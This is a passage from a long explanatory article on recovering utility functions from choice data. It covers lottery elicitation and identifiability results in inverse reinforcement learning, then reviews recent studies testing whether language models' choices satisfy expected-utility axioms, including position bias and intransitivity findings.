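Each outcome between the best and the worst needs its own series of questions. For the three prizes of the common ratio problem, seven questions are enough to locate u(3,000) to within 0.01. For 1,024 trajectories, the experimenter needs about 1,500 comparisons to find the best and the worst, and then 7 × 1,022 = 7,154 questions to locate the utilities of the rest. Choosing the questions differently could not reduce this number much, because placing 1,022 unrelated utilities in one of 100 intervals each takes at least 6,790 yes-or-no answers.

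The experimenter can avoid far more measurements by assuming that the utility function has a particular structure. If the utility of a trajectory is a sum of rewards, for example, the experimenter has to find only one number for each action in each state. Errors in the utilities don't add up when the experimenter predicts choices between lotteries, because expected utility is an average. If every u(c) is correct to within 0.01, so is the expected utility of every lottery.

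### Convergence as data grow

An observer often has to work with whatever menus the agent faced, and some of the choices will be mistakes. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* covers this case as well as error-free choice. Its method finds the expected utility preference that contradicts the fewest choices. Houtman and Maks's measure finds the largest consistent subset of choices in the same way. If the menus are drawn at random from all lotteries, and the agent picks the better option from each menu more than half the time, the estimate converges to the agent's true preference. The observer doesn't need to know how often the agent makes mistakes, or in which menus. But convergence isn't guaranteed if skewed noise makes the agent usually pick the worse option from some menus.

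The estimated utilities may converge slowly to the true ones. Let η be the distance between them, on a fixed scale. For d prizes and a constant error rate, the upper bound on the number of choices needed grows as (1/η) to the power 8(d − 1). If mistakes become more frequent as the options get closer in value, as they do under softmax, the exponent rises by 4. In that case, with three prizes, halving η multiplies the bound by 2²⁰, or about a million. This bound is sufficient, but far fewer choices may be needed. Even so, the general guarantee is weak for lotteries over trajectories.

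Convergence also requires restricting which preferences the observer considers. Total indifference fits every record, so the observer has to exclude it from the start. The paper shows that if almost any other preference is allowed, one can still always find preferences that fit each finite record perfectly but approach total indifference as the record grows. Restricting the search to expected utility preferences prevents this.

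A weaker restriction for money lotteries does the same. It requires mainly that the agent prefers better odds of larger sums. The rank-dependent agent, which distorts probabilities before averaging, meets this requirement. An observer could therefore estimate a preference from the larger class and check whether it satisfies independence, instead of assuming that it does. However, the menus must then cover the whole set of lotteries, not just a small region.

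Estimates of the utility function can go wrong even when estimates of the preference are right. In *Recovering utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) point out that dividing all utilities by a positive number k and adding a constant leaves the preference unchanged, but as k grows, the function approaches a constant, which represents total indifference. For lotteries over a range of money prizes, they prove that if the utility of the worst prize is fixed at 0 and that of the best at 1, the estimated utilities converge to the true ones whenever the estimated preferences converge to the true preference.

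### One policy in one environment

Eliciting utilities works because the experimenter sets the odds. Someone who watches an agent at work has to accept the odds that the environment provides, and even a complete description of the agent's policy may reveal little. (For a deterministic policy, a utility function that merely restates the policy always fits.)

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 which reward functions make a given policy optimal in a known environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem as follows. Let R list the reward for each state, let γ be the discount factor, and let Pₐ be the table of probabilities with which action a leads from one state to another. P_π is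 the same table for the policy's own actions. The policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows π. The condition therefore requires that no other action leads, on average, to better states. It is a set of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, like those in the linear test for lotteries. Any policy satisfies it if all states have the same reward, such as zero.

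Suppose a robot can move freely between a workshop, a kitchen and a hall, and always goes to the workshop and stays there. This policy is optimal exactly when the workshop's reward is at least as high as the other two. The policy doesn't show whether the robot prefers the kitchen or the hall, or how much more it likes the workshop than either.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a given environment, a reward function has the same optimal actions as the original exactly when each state s can be given a value Ψ(s) such that every action optimal in s under the original is worth Ψ(s) and every other action is worth less. An action's worth here is its reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The values Ψ(s) can be any numbers, so the optimal actions leave them open.

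Preferences over all lotteries of trajectories determine much more. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, they fix the utility of each trajectory up to the choice of zero and unit. The reward for each step can still vary in one way. If we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state, the additions cancel along the trajectory except for the starting state's term. If that term is the same for all starting states, the agent's preferences don't change. An observer can therefore know exactly how an agent ranks entire trajectories without knowing which steps it finds rewarding.

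An agent that acts at random reveals more than one that always picks the best action, provided that the observer knows how its randomness works. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, and so follow softmax. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per state, or 30 in total, which leaves 10 numbers free. Cao and colleagues show that these are the values of the 10 states. For any values v(s), exactly one reward function produces the observed policy:

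f(s, a) = ln π(a | s)/β + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)v(s′),

where T gives the probability of each next state. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is just the logarithm of the action's probability divided by β, the reward function that fits any such policy.

### What several environments add

By changing the robot's environment, we can give it the kind of choice an experimenter offers with lotteries. If we lock the workshop and the robot goes to the kitchen, we learn that it likes the kitchen at least as much as the hall. We can then make it choose between staying in the kitchen for good and going through a door that leads to the workshop with probability t and to the hall otherwise, with no way to leave either room. By varying t, we can find the kitchen's reward on a scale from 0 for the hall to 1 for the workshop.

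Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible, using only a logarithmic number of environments. So few are enough because each environment shows what the agent would do in every state. The experimenter still can't determine the reward function's zero or unit, or rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, since an indifferent agent could behave exactly like one with a goal.

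Cao and colleagues prove that a softmax agent's choices can determine its rewards up to a constant when we observe it under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities or two different discount factors. For example, suppose a robot often takes the short road rather than the long one. It may like the road itself or the place it leads to. If we redirect both roads to the same place and the robot still favours the short one, it must like the road itself.

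The discount factors help only if the environment meets a further condition, which *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives in full. The condition fails, for example, if the agent's actions never affect which state comes next. In that case, adding the same amount to the reward for every action in a state has no effect on the agent's policy, whatever the discount factor.

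Without variation of this kind, a reward function that fits perfectly in one environment can give the wrong predictions in the next. Suppose a robot crossing an icy bridge gets over half the time and otherwise slides off. A reward of 1 for getting over and −1 for sliding off averages zero, and so does the reverse. If the two reward functions don't differ in any other way, the robot's behaviour on that bridge can't distinguish them. If better tyres get the robot over 90% of the time, crossing is worth 0.8 under the first reward function and −0.8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards inferred in one environment can imply anything at all about actions whose consequences have different probabilities in another. The result requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, as they usually must if the agent cares about outcomes.

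All these results assume that the agent has the same reward function in every environment. Without this assumption, an observer must again explain each policy separately.

### Unknown beliefs

So far, the observer has known what probabilities the agent assigns to the consequences of its actions. Suppose the observer doesn't know them, and sees the delivery robot wait at the fallen tree instead of turning back. Let the robot's utility be 1 if the road clears and 0 if it waits in vain. Its decision shows only that the probability it assigns to the road clearing is at least as high as its utility for turning back. The probability could be 0.8 and the utility 0.7, or 0.3 and 0.2. If the robot then learns that the true probability is 0.5, it will turn back in the first case and keep waiting in the second.

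If the observer already knows the agent's utilities, behaviour can reveal its beliefs. Levine illustrates a theorem of this kind, by Richens and Everitt, with an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which treatment works, and the experimenter controls the probability that the variable takes a particular value. The probability at which the agent switches treatments reveals its estimates of their effects. This is the elicitation of u(x) with the roles of probability and utility exchanged. The theorem covers agents whose decisions don't affect the variables they are trying to predict. If the agent loses at most δ in every version of the problem, the error in the inferred model is zero at δ = 0 and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

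An observer who knows neither an agent's probabilities nor its utilities can measure both by using lotteries whose odds the agent accepts. The observer first uses these lotteries to measure the agent's utilities. To find the agent's probability that a road will clear, the observer then offers a bet that pays the best outcome if it clears and the worst if it doesn't, and looks for the lottery between those two outcomes that the agent finds equally good. The chance of the best outcome in that lottery is the agent's probability that the road will clear. Chambers and colleagues prove that this kind of data can recover beliefs and utilities together as choices accumulate, if the prizes are money lotteries and the agent prefers more money in every situation.

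The method assumes that a prize is worth the same whichever event occurs. Suppose an agent is indifferent between winning 1,000 if it rains tomorrow and winning 1,000 if it stays dry. It may think the two equally likely and value the money equally in both. Or it may think rain has a probability of 0.8, but find money only a quarter as useful when it rains. It would still be indifferent, because 0.8 × 0.25 equals 0.2 × 1. Without the assumption, bets on the events cannot separate the agent's probabilities from its utilities, because we can multiply the probability of an event by any positive number and divide the utility of every prize in that event by the same number without changing how the agent ranks any bets. Rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 doesn't change the ranking either.

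### Unknown mistakes

An agent that chooses B and C in the common ratio problem fits at least three descriptions. It may maximise expected utility with u(3,000) = 0.85 and make a mistake in the second menu. It may instead have u(3,000) = 0.75 and mistakenly overvalue certainty in the first menu. Or it may distort probabilities and regard both choices as correct. These descriptions predict the same two choices, but they have different implications for what someone should choose on the agent's behalf.

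Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They define a planner as whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the agent's biases and limitations. Any reward function then fits any policy, because some planner turns the one into the other. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because an agent that perfectly maximises R and an agent that perfectly minimises −R behave identically in all of them.

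A natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that describes them both. They show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- the reward is always zero, and the planner produces the observed policy regardless
- the reward is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward
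- the signs of these rewards are reversed, and the planner picks the action with the lowest.

The proof first shows that any planner and reward function that explain the policy contain enough information to generate it, so they can't be much simpler than the policy itself. It then shows that each of the three absurd explanations adds only a few lines of code to the policy. The same method shows that a sensible explanation becomes hardly any more complex if we reverse its signs, so that the agent is trying and failing to avoid everything we thought it wanted.

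They also conjecture that a sensible account of human goals and biases is more complex than the absurd ones. They support this by pointing to how much detail a sensible account would need. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the account would have to include the size of that difference.

One can object that the shortest program for a policy may itself contain a goal. The simplest way to describe a chess program's moves is probably to describe a search for winning positions. Calling the whole program a planner with zero reward doesn't remove the search or the scores it assigns to positions. This objection weakens the first absurd explanation only if we count the structure of the shortest program as evidence about the agent. A person's brain need not work like the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour.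 The objection also doesn't show whether the program maximises scores or minimises their negatives. The difference hardly matters for predicting moves, but it is what someone who wants to help the agent most needs to know.

The usual solution is to assume something about the planner, most often that it is softmax. This treats all mistakes as random, so a systematic mistake looks like a preference. Other researchers have assumed specific biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and inferred their strength together with the agent's preferences. This works better if the assumed biases are the right ones, but behaviour alone can't confirm that. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions are necessary and call them normative, because they include a view of what counts as approximately rational. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational,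 which suggests that people share such assumptions.

Other evidence can make some assumptions more plausible. A person may say they misread a lottery, or may revise a choice after seeing that it conflicts with an axiom they endorse. But what people say is also behaviour, and it helps only if we assume that they usually report their preferences correctly. Evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions goes beyond behaviour, because two agents can behave identically and still work differently inside. If an observer finds that a robot compares the predicted results of several actions before it moves, they have a reason to reject the planner that ignores its reward.

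The tolerance ε is an assumption about the planner. An observer who assumes that the agent never loses more than 0.05 can reject the reversed reward function, except where the stakes are tiny, and keep the intervals for u(x). The choices can rule out a particular tolerance, but they cannot show that the agent's mistakes are as small as they look under the best-fitting utility function.

### A summary of choices or a cause of them

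Philosophers disagree about what a utility function describes when it fits an agent's choices. On the as-if view, the function summarises the agent's preferences, and the agent merely behaves as though it were maximising the function. On the realist view, utilities are states of the agent that help cause its choices, and the choices are evidence about those states.

The theorem itself supports only the as-if view. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda argued that preferences which fit expected utility with ordinary probabilities also fit a different rule with degrees of belief that aren't probabilities, so satisfying the axioms can't show which beliefs the agent really has. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that theorems of this type cannot establish what degrees of belief and utilities are. A realist can accept both arguments and look for other evidence. Levine makes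 a similar point about the theorem on treatments, which lets us extract a model of the world from an agent's behaviour but doesn't show whether the agent contains any representation of it.

The two views differ in what they imply about lotteries the agent has not yet faced. On the as-if view, a function fitted to a finite record implies nothing about new lotteries unless we also assume that the agent will obey the axioms there too. With that assumption, we can make predictions from the interval of 0.6 to 0.7 for u(x). A 50% chance of x, and otherwise the worst outcome, has an expected utility between 0.30 and 0.35. We can therefore predict that the agent will choose it over a 25% chance of the best outcome and reject it for a 40% chance. We can't predict the choice against a 33% chance, because 0.33 falls within the range.

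A realist has reason to expect the utility function to still apply when the menu changes, because the state that caused the earlier choices is still there. The realist also expects that if x becomes less valuable to the agent, every lottery that includes x should lose value in proportion to its chance of x. But predictions also depend on how the agent combines this state with probabilities. The rank-dependent agent's choices between a certain 3,000 and various chances of 4,000 fit expected utility perfectly, but a realist who assumed that the fitted utility function caused these choices would wrongly predict that the agent would choose D over C.

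The views also call for different responses to a failed prediction. Suppose the agent chooses a 25% chance of the best outcome over the 50% chance of x. If the function is only a summary, it no longer fits, and the observer has to change it or add a model of mistakes. A realist can keep the function and suggest that the agent misread the lottery, but should then predict that a clearer description will reverse the choice. If it doesn't, the realist needs a different account of the agent's utilities or of how the agent uses them.

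## What have lottery tests on language models and trained agents found?

Language models choose consistently enough for a fitted utility function to predict most of their choices, and larger models value lotteries closer to the average value of the outcomes. Models that reason before answering come close to maximising expected money in simple gambles. But models' answers depend on the order of the options and the form of the question, and in one direct test the fitted utilities had no detectable effect on how well models did their work. Most of the tests also check a condition that is weaker than the independence axiom or different from it.

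### A utility scale for 500 outcomes

The claim that later studies dispute comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, usually ten times per order, because many models favour one of the labels. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program chose which pairs to ask about next, giving priority to outcomes that looked close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons.

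Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome x has its own average utility μₓ and its own variance σₓ²:

Pr(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

The fitted utilities of larger models more accurately predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fit. To test transitivity, they drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated how often a model's choices would form a cycle. The rate fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for an agent that tossed a coin for every pair.

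A low rate of cycles is weaker evidence of consistency when the outcomes are far apart in value. Suppose a softmax agent chooses x over y 95% of the time, and y over z 95% of the time. It then chooses x over z 99.7% of the time, and its choices form a cycle in only 0.5% of cases. Three random outcomes from a list that includes both kayaks and asteroid impacts will rarely be close in value, so this test contains few of the close choices that tend to produce cycles.

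Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisively each model chose, as a proxy for completeness, and found that larger models were more decisive. But completeness doesn't require decisiveness, since an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies the axiom. An agent with preferential gaps violates the axiom but still has to answer "A" or "B".

### Comparing lotteries with averages

To test the expected utility property, the researchers added lotteries to the list, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, as they had for the other outcomes, and compared that utility with the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. The mean absolute error between the two was smaller for more capable models.

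They found the same trend for what they call implicit lotteries, which are uncertain events with no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning. For these lotteries, the correlation between a model's error and its score on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, was −0.68. A mismatch could come from the model's beliefs about the candidates' chances as well as from how it values uncertainty.

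An error can fall and still be large. A fitted utility scale has no natural unit, so the error has to be compared with the utility gap between the prizes, and then with the errors that other kinds of agent would make. *Utility Engineering* doesn't give those other errors for lotteries. The table below gives them for lotteries with two prizes, as a share of the utility gap between the prizes, assuming that the fitted scale measures each agent's values correctly.

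| Agent | 50% chance of the better prize | 80% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximiser | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank-dependent agent from earlier | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Agent that treats every lottery as a coin toss | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An average error of 0.06 would therefore be compatible with the rank-dependent agent, which violates independence by choosing B and C in the common ratio problem. Tests that use lotteries with even chances are particularly uninformative, because an agent that ignores the stated probabilities passes them perfectly.

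Some of the improvement with capability may come from steadier answers rather than better averaging. If a small model answers erratically, the fitted utilities of its lotteries are imprecise, and imprecision alone increases the mean absolute error. A large error in a small model also wouldn't prove that it violates independence, because a fitted scale can fail the averaging check even when all the axioms hold.

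Mazeika and colleagues compared lotteries with the prizes in them, but did not mix two close options with the same third outcome to see whether the majority choice changed. Their results bear directly on transitivity, but on independence only through the averaging check. They did not test continuity, which no finite record of choices could refute.

### Two-step processes

*Utility Engineering* also contains a test that involves sequences of events. Mazeika and colleagues designed 20 small Markov processes, each with two starting states and two final states. One starting state might lead to the good final state with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.2. If a model values the starting states only for what they lead to, their utilities should satisfy

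U(start) = p · U(good end) + (1 − p) · U(bad end).

The researchers looked for rewards on the two final states that would reproduce the utilities of all four states. Because there are four utilities and only two rewards to adjust, a good fit is not guaranteed. The fit was better for larger models. It became much worse when the researchers replaced the transition probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that, for instance, working hard made a promotion less likely.

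The control shows that the good fit was not automatic and that the models' utilities follow the odds that usually hold in the world. An expected-utility maximiser that accepted the unrealistic odds would have fitted them equally well. So the test supports the idea that models value some states as means to others, but it doesn't show that they can evaluate an unfamiliar process from its stated probabilities, as they would have to do with a lottery over trajectories. The models also compared single states rather than lotteries over complete trajectories.

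### Direct tests of the axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave several families of language models questions that test completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The score is the proportion of decisions that satisfy the axioms. Models that write out their reasoning before answering scored consistently higher than models that answer at once. Tak and colleagues conclude that the models that answer at once are too inconsistent to use in economic experiments.

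They then studied the reasoning model Qwen3-4B in more detail, offering it a choice between a sure sum S and a chance p of winning G, and varying all three numbers. The model switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble at about pG = S, where the two have equal expected value. Its fitted utility for money was nearly linear, and it showed almost no distortion of probabilities. An agent like this satisfies independence in the common ratio problem, where most people violate it. It picks A in the first menu, because 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200 is more than 3,000, and C in the second, because 800 is more than 750.

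The reason may be that the model calculates the expected values and picks the option with the larger one, as it does in Tak and colleagues' illustration of neutral reasoning. This method works for sums of money but gives no guidance on a lottery between a kayak and a tax reform. High compliance on money gambles is therefore weak evidence of compliance on lotteries over the outcomes in the 500-item list.

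The model's attitude to risk also depended on its instructions. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to feel fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the expected values. When the researchers instead added a "fear" signal to the model's internal activations, it gambled less often but still responded to the odds. Both methods lowered the compliance score only modestly. A model can thus be fairly consistent under each prompt without having a single utility function across prompts. An observer who pooled its answers from two prompts would then find violations that appear under neither prompt alone.

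Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. This preference conflicts with many theories of choice under uncertainty, but not with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which cover only known probabilities.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested how twelve models choose between financial portfolios without letting them reason. Each model had to answer with a single token, the unit of text that a language model outputs. The prompt described each portfolio by its expected return and standard deviation. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers could read the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The difference between the two options' logits gives the log-odds of the choice exactly, so they didn't need to estimate frequencies from repeated answers.

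They report results on six axioms, but several of the names mean something different from what they mean in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The same is true of some of the measures in the 500-outcome study:

| Axiom | Measure in the 500-outcome study | Measure in the portfolio study |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How decisively the model chooses | Probability that the answer is one of the option labels |
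| Transitivity | Cycles among three outcomes | Cycles among three portfolios |
| Continuity | None | Whether the model passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves |
| Independence | Utility of a lottery against the average of its prizes | Whether adding a worse third portfolio changes the odds between the other two |

Eleven of the twelve models ranked at least 95.7% of the scored triples transitively, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so for 85.7%. All twelve always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, once the researchers had corrected for the position of the options. This correction may explain why models without reasoning look better here than in Tak and colleagues' results.

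The independence scores were much lower, ranging from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 is perfect. At a score of 0.122, adding a third option changes the odds between the original two by a factor of about 15, and at 0.920 by about 17%. These results violate Luce's rule for choice frequencies, but they don't by themselves violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries with a third lottery, not adding a third option to the menu.

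The portfolio study does contain some indirect evidence about the latter. Buchanan and Foster fitted the formula

U = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²,

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and R is the expected squared return. This is the expected value of u(x) = x − βx². If a coin decides between two portfolios, the μ and R of the mixture are the averages of theirs, and so U is too. For the seven open-weight models, the formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in log-odds. All twelve models were risk averse, with values of β from 0.003 to 0.011. But a formula that penalised σ instead of R would violate independence, and a good fit for one formula doesn't exclude the other.

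### The position of the options

Buchanan and Foster also offered each model two identical portfolios. A model without position bias would choose each label half the time. They scored this on an index of what they call reflexivity,

1 − |Pr(A) − Pr(B)| / (Pr(A) + Pr(B)),

which is 1 for an unbiased model and 0 for a model that always picks the same label. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which means that they picked their favourite label more than 95% of the time.

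The researchers regard this as economically harmless, because it doesn't matter which of two identical portfolios a model picks. They also report that the bias appears only when the portfolios are identical, which is hard to reconcile with their method, in which the favoured label adds the same amount to the log-odds on every menu. If it does, dividing that amount by the effect on the log-odds of one extra percentage point of expected return (with R held fixed) gives the extra return the other option would need to make up for its position. The figures below are approximate because they come from average scores.

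| Model | Reflexivity | Share for the favoured label | Return needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 60% | 1.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 58% | 8.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 87% | 11 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 99% | 16 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 96% | 31 points |

Expected returns in the experiment ranged only from 2% to 18%, so for Ministral the position of an option could outweigh any difference in return. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest reflexivity score of all twelve models, but this is partly because nothing about a portfolio affects its choices much. Relative to its response to returns, Llama's position bias is five times that of Gemma 2.

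Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias as a sign of indifference, where a model that has no preference but has to answer always says "A" or always says "B". They average the answers over both orders of the options, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split and noticeably improves their utility model's predictions of held-out choices.

However, a model can also pick "A" in both orders because its preference is too weak to overcome the bias. Suppose the label A adds 3 to an option's log-odds of being chosen, and the model's preference for x over y adds 1 to the log-odds of x. The model then picks x 98% of the time when x is option A and 12% of the time when x is option B. The average is 55%, which looks almost like indifference, but without the bias the model would pick x 73% of the time. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by averaging the log-odds instead of the frequencies,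 which gives the correct value, (4 − 2)/2 = 1.

Averaging the frequencies also distorts the utility scale. If the preference is worth 4 instead of 1, the average frequency is 87%. Converted back to log-odds, the averages for preferences of 1 and 4 are 0.2 and 1.9, so a preference that is four times as strong looks nine times as strong. Position bias alone could therefore make a lottery with exactly the right utility fail the averaging check.

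If the bias is strong and the model otherwise chooses without noise, the averaged choices form a semiorder in Luce's sense. The model seems indifferent between two lotteries when their utilities differ by less than the bias.

### The form of the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the wording. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. The utilities they fitted for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these variations. But in every version, the model had to choose between two outcomes.

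Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, changed the kind of question. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a written description of a person's preferences, and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways:

- What is the most this person would pay for the item?
- Given two items and their prices, how much would the second price have to change to make the person indifferent?

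If a single utility function in dollars produces both kinds of answer, the answers have to agree. Suppose the model says the person would pay 400 dollars for one flight and 500 for another, and the listed prices are 300 and 350. The first flight leaves the person 100 dollars better off and the second 150, so the second price could rise by 50 dollars before the person was indifferent between the two. Ford and colleagues let every item have any dollar value, found the values that best fitted the model's average answers, and measured the remaining error.

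Each model gave 4,500 answers, 15 to each question. The questions formed nine groups, which paired each of three domains with each of three personal descriptions. Tests rejected consistency in all nine groups for five of the six models, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6. The remaining error was between 2% and 6% of typical prices for flights and apartments, but between 19% and 45% for hotels. Qwen had the largest hotel error, at 247 dollars, so its smaller number of rejections doesn't make it the most consistent model. Its answers probably vary more from one call to the next, which makes inconsistencies harder to detect.

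Most of the inconsistencies were between answers to the two kinds of question. When Ford and colleagues compared an answer to the second kind with the difference between two answers to the first, they found a significant mismatch in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. When they used only the second kind and compared a direct answer with the sum of two smaller steps, they found a mismatch in 6% to 69% of cases. In 2% to 13% of the comparisons between the two kinds of question, the answers clearly favoured opposite options.

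This shows that a utility scale fitted to one kind of question may not apply to another, but it doesn't contradict the finding that one scale fits a model's forced choices well. Many people also price lotteries in ways that are inconsistent with how they choose between them, and Ford and colleagues did not test whether people would do better on the same questions. Their test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at every price, which may be wrong for expensive items such as apartments. The model was judging somebody else's preferences, so its answers may be inconsistent even if its own preferences are not.

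### Intransitivity beyond ordinary noise

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, challenge the idea of a single scale even for one kind of question. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two American cities is larger, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

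Their test uses *strong stochastic transitivity*. If an agent chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it must choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices:

Pr(x over z) ≥ max[Pr(x over y), Pr(y over z)].

Any model with one fixed scale and the same independent noise on every item satisfies this condition. A finite record can still violate it through sampling error, so Chawla and colleagues simulated how large the violations would be for an agent with a single ranking. The observed violations were larger than the simulated ones in every combination of model and task for which they report this comparison, even when they analysed each wording and each order of the options separately. The average excess ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, to 0.09, for OLMo 3 7B on the self-driving car dilemmas. The smallest excess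 is statistically significant but has no practical importance.

The violations are consistent with the utility model in *Utility Engineering*, because that model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose x has an average utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while y and z have averages of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5. The agent then chooses x over y 69% of the time, y over z 92% of the time, and x over z 83% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity fails because 83% is less than 92%, even though the agent has a single utility scale and its majority choices follow the order of the average utilities.

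However, Chawla and colleagues describe a cycle in majority choices, which unequal variances can't produce. The model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No single scale fits these choices under either noise model. The frequency of such cycles matters more for the dispute than the average excess does.

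Looking at each order separately doesn't remove position bias either. Although the labels are random letters, the item that comes earlier in the researchers' list always appears in the same position in the prompt within each of these subsets. Suppose this position adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing the item there, and three items, in list order, have utilities of 0, 2.4 and 4.8 in the same units. The first item then beats the second by 0.6, the second beats the third by 0.6, and the third beats the first by 1.8, so the choices form a cycle even though the model has a single utility scale. Averaging over both orders removes this effect, and the violations also appear in most of the pooled data. But the pooled data mix four different wordings, each of which might shift the model's scale. A cleaner control would average over the two orders with the wording fixed.

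Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings and uses one of them at random for each answer. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry scales, with an added chance of a random guess. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single scale did. In the city task, one of the rankings they found for DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities, and another put it forty-first. This looks more like unstable knowledge than a conflict of values.

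The mixture doesn't explain all the violations. The method found only one ranking for Gemma 4 31B on the self-driving car dilemmas and for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, yet the excess was 0.03 for Gemma and 0.08 for OLMo, the latter among the largest in the study. These cases must have another cause, such as position bias or errors that depend on the particular pair.

Even where the mixture fits, it isn't evidence against expected utility. An agent that draws a ranking at random and follows it is described by a random utility model in the broad sense, although Chawla and colleagues use the term only for models with a single scale. If each ranking came from its own expected utility function, the agent would be an example of random expected utility, and every ranking it drew would satisfy all four axioms. The items in these tasks contain no lotteries, so the data can't show whether the rankings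 come from expected utility functions.

This result differs from the 2025 claim of coherence in several points of method. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 very different outcomes, where close calls are rare, and reported the lowest rates of cycles for their largest models, which included Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Chawla and colleagues used 50 similar items and models with at most 35 billion parameters. Mazeika and colleagues measured how well a single scale predicts choices, while Chawla and colleagues tested whether the remaining errors are random. A scale can predict most choices correctly even if its errors follow a pattern.

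### Models trained towards a known utility function

Nobody knows an ordinary language model's true utility function, so an observer can't check whether the one fitted to its choices is right. If a model has been trained to have a particular utility function, the observer can compare the fitted function with that one.

Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk. They picked a value of β for the formula μ − βR, calculated the log-odds that it implied for each pair of portfolios, and trained the model to reproduce them. One version used β = 0.0001, which is almost neutral towards risk, and another used β = 0.0045. Both versions' choices closely matched their targets. On portfolios like these, the trained models approximately maximise a known expected utility function. The experiment doesn't establish that they would apply the same attitude to risk to lotteries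 over other outcomes, or to decisions that involve many steps.

Mazeika and colleagues trained the same model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another language model played six citizens for each question. Training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on held-out forced-choice questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. The researchers also asked the model open questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire, and counted how often it chose the option with the highest fitted utility. This share was 36.6% before training and 30.0% afterwards, so training did not make the model's open answers follow its utilities more closely.

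### From stated preferences to action

In the same open-question test, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. How much this shows depends on the number of options, since random guessing would succeed half the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten. The questions also ask the model what it would choose, so they are close to the forced choices used to derive the utilities.

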